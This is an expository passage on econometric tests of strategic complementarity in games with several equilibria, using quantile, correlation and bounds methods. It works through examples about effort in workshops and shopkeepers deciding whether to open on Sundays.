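Corporate bonds are often hard to sell. *Investor flows and fragility in corporate bond funds* (Goldstein, Jiang and Ng, 2017) finds that money leaves these funds after bad performance more readily than it enters after good performance.

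### Tests that allow for several equilibria

A statistical model usually needs one predicted outcome, or one set of probabilities over outcomes, for each set of conditions. The effort game with t = 0.05 has three equilibria, 0.061, 0.395 and 1, and doesn't give the probability of each. A researcher can assume a rule for choosing among them, but a wrong rule can distort every other estimate.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by using a global game that has only one, so they test the complementarity and the global-game assumptions together. Amiti and colleagues estimate best responses, which hold in every equilibrium. Several other methods also don't require a single equilibrium or a rule for choosing one.

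Echenique and Komunjer's 2009 test uses the high and low quantiles of a distribution instead of its average. Suppose 80% of workshops are in the top equilibrium and 20% in the bottom one when t = 0, but half are in each when t = 0.05. Average effort falls from 0.8 to 0.53, but the 10th percentile rises from 0 to 0.061, and the 90th stays at 1.

The test requires that some groups play the smallest equilibrium and some the largest under every condition compared. If every workshop played 1 when t = 0 and 20% moved to 0.061 when t = 0.05, the 10th percentile of effort would fall even though the theory was correct. The test also concerns the effect of t on effort, so it isn't direct evidence that one player's effort encourages another's.

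Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang's 2012 test uses the presence of several equilibria to detect whether one player's choice encourages or discourages the same choice by others. It assumes that players' private information is independent once we account for the conditions the researcher can observe. Given those conditions, if all the groups in the data play the same equilibrium, their members' choices are uncorrelated. Any correlation must therefore come from groups playing different equilibria, and its sign shows the direction of the interaction.

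Suppose two shopkeepers in each town decide whether to open on Sundays. Each opens with probability 80% in half of the towns and 20% in the other half. Across all the towns, each shop is open half of the time, so both would be open 25% of the time if their choices were unrelated. Both are actually open 34% of the time, which suggests that their choices are complements.

With substitutes, the first shopkeeper might open 80% of the time and the second 20% in some towns, with the probabilities reversed in the others. Both shops would then be open at once only 16% of the time. If every town played the same equilibrium, the shopkeepers' decisions would be uncorrelated and the test would be uninformative. And if some towns had more Sunday visitors than others and the researcher didn't know this, that difference would look like complementarity.

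Andrés Aradillas-López and Amit Gandhi's 2016 method covers ordered choices, such as how many stores a chain opens in a town. They also assume independent private information. Across similar towns, a chain's number of stores shouldn't covary negatively with the part of its payoff that depends on rivals' choices and affects its gain from another store, whichever equilibria the chains play. If stores were complements, for example, a chain shouldn't tend to open fewer stores where its rivals open more. Using data on pharmacy chains, they rejected the usual assumption that rivals affect one another equally and by the same amount in markets of every size.

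**Impossible combinations.** Natalia Lazzati, John Quah and Koji Shirai ask whether any mix of groups with rising best responses could have produced the data if each group can play any of its equilibria. Suppose a city offers randomly chosen pairs of shopkeepers a subsidy for opening on Sundays. Without the subsidy, only the first shop opens in 30% of pairs and only the second in 25%.

1. A shopkeeper who opens alone would also open if the other did, because of complementarity.
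2. The subsidy makes opening more attractive, so this shopkeeper would open with it whatever the other did.
3. At least one shop would therefore open in these 55% of pairs if they had the subsidy.

Because the city chose the pairs at random, the subsidized pairs should be similar to the others. If both shops stayed closed in clearly more than 45% of the subsidized pairs, the data would contradict the model, no matter how the pairs chose among their equilibria. Passing this test wouldn't prove complementarity, because shopkeepers who ignored each other would also pass.
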